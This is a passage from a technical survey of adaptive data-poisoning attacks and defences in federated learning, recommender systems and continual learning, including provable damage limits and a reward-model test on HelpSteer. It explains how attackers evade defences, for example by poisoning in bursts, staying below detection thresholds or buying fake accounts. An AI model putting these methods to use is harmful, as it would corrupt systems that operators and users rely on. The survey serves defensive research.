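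One step of the theorem also seems to be wrong. Let $p$ be the share of honest participants, and suppose two copies of the model start at different points and receive the same corrupted updates. According to the theorem, the distance between them shrinks to at most $p$ times its size in every round, for any small learning rate $\eta$. But when $\eta$ is close to zero, the models hardly move, so the distance can't shrink that much. For small $\eta$ the correct factor is $1-p\eta\alpha$.

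The conclusion survives this correction and even becomes stronger. In each round, wrong data shift the simulated model by at most $p\eta L_z\delta$, where $L_z$ measures how strongly the gradient depends on the data. Later rounds shrink that shift, so the total is at most

$$\frac{p\,\eta\,L_z\,\delta}{p\,\eta\,\alpha} = \frac{L_z\,\delta}{\alpha}.$$

Since only the final loss counts, training on the wrong data lowers the attackers' result by at most $2L\delta\,(L_z/\alpha + p)$, where $L$ measures how fast the loss changes with the model and the data. Li and colleagues concluded that this reduction grows with the square root of the number of attack steps, but the limit here doesn't grow with the number of steps. The victim's forgetting makes planning necessary, but it also keeps simulation errors from accumulating.

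### Trial and error against a recommender

*PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses reinforcement learning without a simulator of the victim. Its attacker creates fake user behaviour, such as clicks on a shop's products, and feeds it to a recommender whose algorithm and parameters it can't see. Its only feedback is a reward that an outsider could observe, such as how often the shop recommends a seller's kettle to accounts the seller controls.

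Each action is a choice of which product to click, and a shop may have a million products. Song and colleagues arrange the products in a binary tree, so the policy picks one through a series of left-or-right choices. In a balanced tree, twenty choices are enough for a million products. They tested the method on eight common recommendation algorithms and four datasets and report good results across the algorithms.

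Training an attack on a live recommender is difficult because it takes so many trials. To get one reward, the attacker has to inject fake activity, wait until the recommender has learned from it, and look at the new recommendations. If the shop updates nightly, the attacker gets one trial a night, and the 80,000 simulated rounds that Li and colleagues used against Krum would take 219 years. A recommender attack may need far fewer, but even 500 nights is more than 16 months. Researchers can restore a clean recommender before each trial, but an attacker can't, because earlier fake clicks stay in the shop's records. Those clicks affect later results and give the shop more chances to notice the fake accounts.

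*Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) trains its attack policy on a simulated recommender. Retraining the simulator after every fake click would be slow, so the attack estimates each click's effect with influence functions, which approximate how adding one training item would change a model. In the paper's tests, the attack promoted products better than every method it was compared with. But the attacker can't be sure that what works on the simulator will also work on an unknown victim. In federated learning, attackers repeatedly receive the victim's real parameters, so their simulator can start from the victim's actual model.

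Simple attacks on recommenders can also be effective. In *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* (2022), including the promoted product in otherwise random fake profiles made the attack much stronger. PoisonRec and the paper's own learned attack did better than the random ones, and the paper's attack usually improved further when it always started from the promoted product instead of letting the policy choose the starting point. The review *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) lists low data efficiency and unstable learning as the remaining problems of learned attacks.

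### Attacks since 2022

Later work on federated learning has turned to backdoors, which make a model misbehave on inputs with a particular feature but leave it accurate on others. *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning*, a 2023 follow-up to the work of Li and colleagues, again trains a far-sighted policy in a simulator and finds existing defences insufficient. *POLAR* (2025) reduces the set of possible actions differently, with a policy that selects which layers of the network to corrupt. *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning-Based Poisoning Attack Framework Against Federated Learning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on many variants of a task so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Li and colleagues had suggested this for attacking systems whose details the attacker doesn't know.

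Attackers may not need a learned policy, though. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) formulates a separate optimisation problem for each aggregation rule and reports that the resulting attacks broke every rule it tested. For an attacker who knows the rule, solving such a problem may be simpler than reinforcement learning.

*Stealth by Conformity* (2025) relies on feedback from the real system instead. Its attacker uses indirect signs of how the server treated its last update to adjust the balance between doing harm and looking normal. This raised the attack's success rate by 47% on average across nine robust rules and two datasets. The attacker adjusts during training, as a replanning attacker does, so a wrong guess about the defence should matter less. However, it needs a signal that the server could try to hide.

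Some of the newest recommender attacks no longer rely on trial and error. *AlignPoison* (2026) targets recommenders that generate the next product the way a language model generates the next word. It queries the clean recommender, estimates which contexts are most susceptible to fake histories, and uses a formula to divide a fixed number of fake histories among them. The attacker makes the whole plan before injecting anything and needs no rewards from earlier attacks. This suits a shop that updates its recommender slowly, but the plan can't adapt if the recommender changes in the meantime.

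The number of accounts an attacker can control is another practical limit. Earlier attacks typically needed more than 1% of a platform's users, which is over 100,000 accounts on a platform with ten million. *IndirectAD* (2025) tested attacks with 0.1% and 0.05%. On the same platform, 0.05% would be 5,000 accounts, which a seller could plausibly buy.

### Defences that learn as well

Li and colleagues suggested that a server could defend itself by changing its aggregation rule or the number of selected participants during training. *FedStrategist* (2025) tries the first idea. A learned agent on the server chooses among averaging, the median and Krum based on how similar the incoming updates are and how much they vary. In a test with 5 malicious participants out of 20, no single rule was best throughout. Krum failed completely when participants' data differed strongly, because honest updates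 were then no longer close together. The agent learned to avoid the rules that did badly.

That test used a standard attack with large corrupted updates, which are relatively easy to spot. An attacker who knew how the agent chooses could include the agent in the simulator and train against it. Switching between rules makes attacking harder, but a policy trained on the whole system could learn what makes the agent switch.

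*Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024) prepares the defence for such attackers. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. The server commits first, without knowing what kind of attacker it faces. The designers use reinforcement learning in simulation to train strong attack policies, then train the defence against a mixture of them. The defence adapts further once real training begins. The paper reports strong results against several kinds of attack, including attacks of unknown type.

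The paper also proves that training converges to an approximate equilibrium, where small changes to the strategies no longer bring much improvement. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ steps with $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples each, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many samples. The guarantee is local, so an attacker with a very different strategy might still do better.

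The server has some advantages over attackers in simulation. It knows its own aggregation rule and can train for months before the first round, while the attackers in the study by Li and colleagues had eight hours. But the server can't see the participants' data either, and it has to guess how many attackers there are and what they want. If the simulated attackers are weaker than the real ones, the defence may look safe when it isn't. For example, a server that tested FLTrust only against the compressed policy from the 28-parameter test would have wrongly judged it safe.

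The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes two main kinds of defense. One filters out suspicious users, and the other makes the model more robust, for instance by giving less weight to doubtful records or adding information such as product descriptions. A shop can combine these with slower feedback, which limits a seller who learns to attack by trial and error. If the shop waits a week before letting new accounts influence its recommendations, the seller gets only about one informative trial a week. Honest new customers would also wait a week for recommendations that fit them.

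## Upper limits on what any adaptive attacker can achieve

A defence trained against simulated attackers may fail against a stronger attacker that nobody simulated. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proven upper limit on the damage any attacker with given powers can do, whether that attacker is greedy, plans ahead or uses a learned policy. Earlier certificates mostly covered attackers who alter a fixed dataset once, before training. Bose and colleagues derived what they believe are the first general certificates for attackers who watch the model learn and adapt their attack in response.

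In their set-up, each item comes from the attacker with probability $\varepsilon$ and is otherwise a clean draw from $P$. The attacker may use everything that has happened so far, may know $P$ and has unlimited computing power. There is no perturbation cost, but every poisoned item must lie within a permitted set, for instance because the victim rejects outliers. The attacker aims to maximize the long-run average of some damage $D(\theta)$, such as the model's error on clean data.

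### How one function limits every attack

Take any function $v$ that assigns a number to each possible model, and let

$$C = \max_{\theta,\,a}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[v(\theta')\,\big|\,\theta,a\big] + D(\theta) - v(\theta)\Big).$$

Here $\theta$ ranges over all models, $a$ ranges over all permitted poisoned items, and $\theta'$ is the model after the next update. The expectation is over whether the item is poisoned and, if it isn't, which clean item is drawn. For any $v$ that is bounded below, the long-run average damage is at most $C$.

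The proof takes a few lines. By the definition of $C$, every step satisfies

$$D(\theta_t) \le C + v(\theta_t) - \mathbb{E}[v(\theta_{t+1})].$$

When these inequalities are added up over $T$ steps, each value of $v$ in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the first and the last remain:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[D(\theta_t)] \le C + \frac{\mathbb{E}[v(\theta_1)]-\mathbb{E}[v(\theta_{T+1})]}{T}.$$

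If $v$ is never negative, the last term is at most $\mathbb{E}[v(\theta_1)]/T$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows. The argument holds however the attacker chose the poisoned items.

A good $v$ measures how much damage the current model will lead to later. An attacker who does little damage now so as to do more later raises $v$. $C$ limits a sum that includes this increase, so the certificate also holds against attackers who plan ahead.

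A poor choice of $v$ gives a limit that is correct but too high to be useful. Bose and colleagues derive the same inequality using linear programming, and show that under a technical condition the best possible $v$ gives a limit equal to the damage from the best possible attack. They cannot search all functions in practice, so they consider only quadratic ones, $v(\theta)=\theta^\top A\theta + b^\top\theta$.

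For a victim that estimates a mean, with squared error as the damage, the expression inside the maximum is then quadratic in the model and the poisoned item. A multiplier $\nu$ replaces the limit on the item's size with a penalty for exceeding it. The maximum is finite only if a matrix built from $A$ and $\nu$ has no negative eigenvalues, and the maximum is jointly convex in $A$, $b$ and $\nu$, so standard software can find the best quadratic. The matrix printed in the paper has a minus sign in front of $\nu$ where it needs a plus, and no choice of $A$ and $\nu$ meets the condition with the minus sign.

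### One poisoned item in twenty

The following calculation applies the method to the running average, with $\eta = 0.01$ and clean items of mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The attacker controls each item with probability $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and can set the items it controls to any value within 10 of $\mu$. The damage is $(\theta-\mu)^2$.

The simplest attack never adapts and always sends $\mu + 10$. This shifts the average by $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$. The mixed stream has a variance of 5.7, so the average also fluctuates, and the damage comes to

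$$0.5^2 + \frac{0.01}{1.99}\times 5.7 \approx 0.279.$$

For the certificate, take $v = A(\theta-\mu)^2$ and write $x$ for the distance between $\theta$ and $\mu$. The worst poisoned item lies at the edge of the permitted range, on the side where the average already is. The expression to maximise is then

$$-(0.0199A-1)\,x^2 + 0.0099A\,x + 0.000595A,$$

and its largest value over $x$ is

$$\frac{(0.00495A)^2}{0.0199A-1} + 0.000595A.$$

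This is smallest at $A \approx 91.5$, where it equals about 0.304. So any attack, even an adaptive one, can do at most about 9% more damage than always sending the same item.

The actual gain from adapting is well under 1%, and the rest of the 9% comes from allowing only quadratic functions. The best adaptive attack pushes the average further from $\mu$ on whichever side it is on. Once the average is around 0.5 above $\mu$, it rarely crosses back, so this attack and the constant one almost always send the same item.

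The same formulas give the results for other learning rates.

| Learning rate $\eta$ | Damage without an attack | Damage from the constant push | Certificate | Most that adapting could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 30% |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.279 | 0.304 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.253 | 0.256 | 1% |

At $\eta = 0.1$, a single poisoned item moves the average by up to about 1, so the average often crosses $\mu$ and an attacker who reacts can gain more. Slower learning removes the fluctuations but not the shift of 0.5, so the damage never falls below 0.25.

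Planning made a large difference in the earlier running-average attack because the seller paid for every fake order and had to weigh that expense against later benefits. The attacker here, like Kloft and Laskov's, faces no such tradeoff because a full-strength push is penalized no more than a weak one.

The other difference is the starting point. Most of the seller's discounted cost came before the steady state, and that period doesn't affect a long-run average. If the victim starts at $\mu$, then $v(\theta_1) = 0$ and the limit of 0.304 holds for an attack of any length. If it starts 3 away from $\mu$, the limit on the average damage rises by about $824/T$, an increase that stays above 0.01 for more than 80,000 steps.

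### Attackers the certificate doesn't cover

The certificate relies on the attacker being unable to choose which items to poison. Suppose the attacker still controlled one item in twenty overall but could send 100 poisoned items in a row every 2,000 steps. The average would still be 0.5 too high over time, but it would climb to about 6.3 above $\mu$ in each burst. The damage would be about 1.85, six times the certificate, because a few large errors add more squared error than many small ones with the same total. A seller with many fake accounts could create such bursts by using all the accounts in the same week.

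The certificate also assumes that the next clean item is random from the attacker's point of view, so it doesn't cover the clairvoyant attack. This hardly matters for the running average, because knowing future clean items helps the attacker so little. It is less clear how much that knowledge helps against other victims. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026), which studies linear models that speed up database lookups, lists the gap between attackers who know all future updates and those who don't know them as a key challenge for further work.

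### Choosing the victim's settings

An operator can calculate the certificate for several versions of a learning algorithm and choose the one with the best trade-off between loss on clean data and robustness. Bose and colleagues minimise the loss on clean data plus $\kappa$ times the certificate, where $\kappa$ sets the weight given to robustness. Since the operator doesn't know $P$ in advance, Bose and colleagues average this sum over several similar data distributions.

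The first test of this approach was estimating a mean in 20 dimensions. The victim adds random noise to each update, and the size and shape of that noise were tuned on 10 random normal distributions. The noise was then tested on 50 others, with different learning rates and shares of poisoned items. The victim with tuned noise had a much lower error under attack than the one without.

The theory doesn't explain this improvement. In the printed formula, noise adds $\eta^2$ times the trace of $AS$ to the certificate, where $S$ is the noise's covariance matrix. Since $A$ must be positive, this term can only raise the limit. In the scalar example, noise with a variance of 1 would raise the damage from the constant push by 0.005. The formula for clean data also ignores that noise accumulates over many updates, which makes its effect about fifty times larger at $\eta = 0.01$. If the optimisation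 had followed these formulas exactly, it would have chosen no noise. The noise may have disrupted the particular attack tested, or the code may differ from the text, but the result is weak evidence that noise protects against the strongest attacker.

Regularisation, which pulls the model towards zero at every update, has mixed effects too. With regularisation of strength $s$, the poisoned running average settles at up to

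$$\frac{0.5 + s\,|\mu|}{1+s}$$

from the true mean. This is less than 0.5 only if $\mu$ itself is within 0.5 of zero. Otherwise the attacker can push in the same direction as the regularisation and do more harm than before.

### Certificates for linear classifiers

The classifier experiments tuned the learning rate and the regularisation. The victim separates two classes with a weighted sum of the features. It minimises the hinge loss, which is zero for items it classifies correctly by a wide enough margin, so it learns only from the others. Every item has length at most 1, so regularisation of strength $s$ keeps the length of the weight vector below $1/s$ and the loss below $1 + 1/s$.

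Whether the victim learns from an item depends on the current model, which makes the maximum in the certificate hard to compute. Bose and colleagues replace each yes-or-no choice for the clean items with a number between 0 and 1, and replace products of unknowns with simpler linear limits. Each replacement can only raise the computed maximum, so the certificate remains valid but becomes looser.

The image tests used pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. A pretrained ResNet18 extracted features from every image, which were then compressed to 30. For the digits, the settings were chosen on pairs such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 8, then tested on 1 and 7. The certificates covered attackers who control between 1% and 5% of the items.

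Any specific attack gives a lower limit on the damage the best attacker can do, and Bose and colleagues simulated three simple ones. The first takes a random item and changes it by a single large gradient step that increases the victim's loss. The second does the same with several small steps. The third picks a clean item and flips its label. The best of the three always did less damage than the certified upper limit. The paper shows the size of the gap only in plots.

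The best possible attack lies somewhere in that gap, but the experiments can't determine where. The certificate may be too high because of the quadratic $v$ and the replacements. The attacks may also be too weak, since none plans ahead or uses a learned policy. Planning may not add much here because, as with the running average, the victim caps the size of each item and larger changes carry no penalty. But the classifier isn't linear in its updates, so only a test with a planner could show whether planning helps much.

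Short simulations can also make the gap to the certificate look wider than it is, because an attack that stops well before the classifier forgets an item shows only part of its long-run damage. The tested learning rates ran from 0.00005 to 0.005 and the regularisation strengths from 0.003 to 0.06. The classifier forgets an item after about 3,300 steps with the fastest combination and almost 7 million with the slowest.

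The last test used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated chatbot responses for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The victim was a reward model that computed a weighted sum of 30 features derived from the prompt and the response. Poorly chosen settings had high certificates and performed badly under the simulated attacks, while settings with low certificates performed better. So even a loose certificate can help an operator compare settings.

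This reward model is much simpler than those used to train chatbots. The ratings from 0 to 4 become numbers from $-1$ to 1, and the model learns from the product of the rating and the features. A rating of 2 becomes 0, so the model learns nothing from that response. It stops learning from a response rated 4 once it predicts a reward of 1, but keeps learning from one rated 3 until it predicts a reward of 2. The model can separate good responses from bad ones but isn't designed to rank good ones correctly.

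Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work. They suggest using AI to search for better functions $v$, since AI systems have found similar functions that prove the stability of physical systems. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) offers another framework for certifying training against poisoning, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture, starting point, data and settings.

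Some learning methods come with their own guarantee. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) adjusts language models using only users' preferences, and limits the probability that poisoned preferences change the final model. The number of preferences an attacker must control per round to have a significant effect grows with the square root of the number of users. With a hundred times as many users, the attacker therefore needs ten times as many poisoned preferences, though this number is only a tenth as large relative to the number of users.

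### When the attacker can strike only a few times

With a constant chance of poisoning, the shift in the running average never goes away. If the attacker can poison only a fixed number of items, clean data may eventually outweigh them. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* examines this for a model that learns one task after another. The update after each task fits the model to the new data but penalizes changes from its previous parameters.

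The paper first shows why frequent attacks are so hard to stop. Suppose the model is a single number and the attacker shifts the data in every task by $\Delta$. If $c_t$ is the share of the old model that survives task $t$, the average error after $T$ tasks is

$$m_T = \Delta + c_1c_2\cdots c_T\,(m_0-\Delta).$$

If the product of the $c_t$ shrinks to zero, the model ends up wrong by $\Delta$. If it doesn't, the model never fully corrects its initial error $m_0$, even without an attack. No penalty schedule avoids both problems. In this example no other method could either, because the poisoned data look exactly like clean data with a true value higher by $\Delta$.

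Even if the attacker poisons only $K$ tasks, each change may be so large that clean data take very long to outweigh it. The victim therefore needs a way to detect large changes. A sudden jump in the parameters doesn't prove that the latest task was poisoned, because a clean task that corrects earlier poisoning can also cause one. The paper's defence combines the last two updates so that the influence of everything before them cancels. If the resulting score is too high, the victim returns to the model it had before those two updates.

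For linear regression with poisoned labels, the paper sets the threshold so that clean tasks cause a false alarm with probability at most $\delta$ over the whole run. An attack that stays below the threshold can shift one task by an amount of order $\sqrt{T/\delta}$. The final model gives each task a weight of about $1/T$, so $K$ such attacks shift it by at most about $K/\sqrt{\delta T}$. The squared error they cause is therefore of order

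$$\frac{K^2}{\delta T},$$

which vanishes as the number of tasks grows.

This guarantee is weak until the number of tasks is large. In the one-number case with $K = 10$, $T = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit on the attack's contribution is 20 times the noise variance of a single task, while the error without an attack is 0.01 times that variance. With 100,000 tasks, the limit falls to 0.02 times the variance. A tighter threshold is possible if extreme noise is rare, and the guarantee can then hold even if the number of poisoned tasks grows over time, as long as it grows more slowly than the total number of tasks.

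The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't know the next task. How clearly a poisoned task shows up in the score depends partly on the data that follow, so an attacker who wants to be sure of avoiding detection has to prepare for the most revealing next task. The proof doesn't cover an attacker willing to risk detection, who could make a larger change and sometimes succeed, or one who knows the future, who could poison the stream just before a task that reveals little.

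In the experiments, the attacker poisoned 10 of 100 tasks, each with 500 images. One victim was a single layer trained on CIFAR-100 on top of a fixed image network, and the other was a small network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. The check detected every attack on both victims. With the defence, accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed close to that of a model that was not attacked. Accuracy changed little when the attacks happened, so monitoring it alone would have been a poor way to detect them.

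These attacks were easy to spot, however. On CIFAR-100, the attacker added 10 to each of the 768 features of every image in randomly chosen tasks. The victim raised an alarm if the score exceeded 2.5 times its recent average, rather than using the threshold from the proof. An attacker who knew this rule could make changes just small enough to avoid the alarm, but the experiments don't include such an attacker.

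The check also can't protect a model whose tasks are nearly all poisoned, because the victim would discard almost everything it learned. Limited noise with an average of zero slows learning but doesn't prevent it, because the noise averages out over many tasks. For attacks that add such noise, the paper instead adjusts the penalty to make the model less sensitive to the features the attacker can exploit most. Another victim had no penalty and retrained on stored examples from earlier tasks along with the new data. It did better than a victim with the standard penalty when attacks were occasional, but worse when the attacker added noise to every task.
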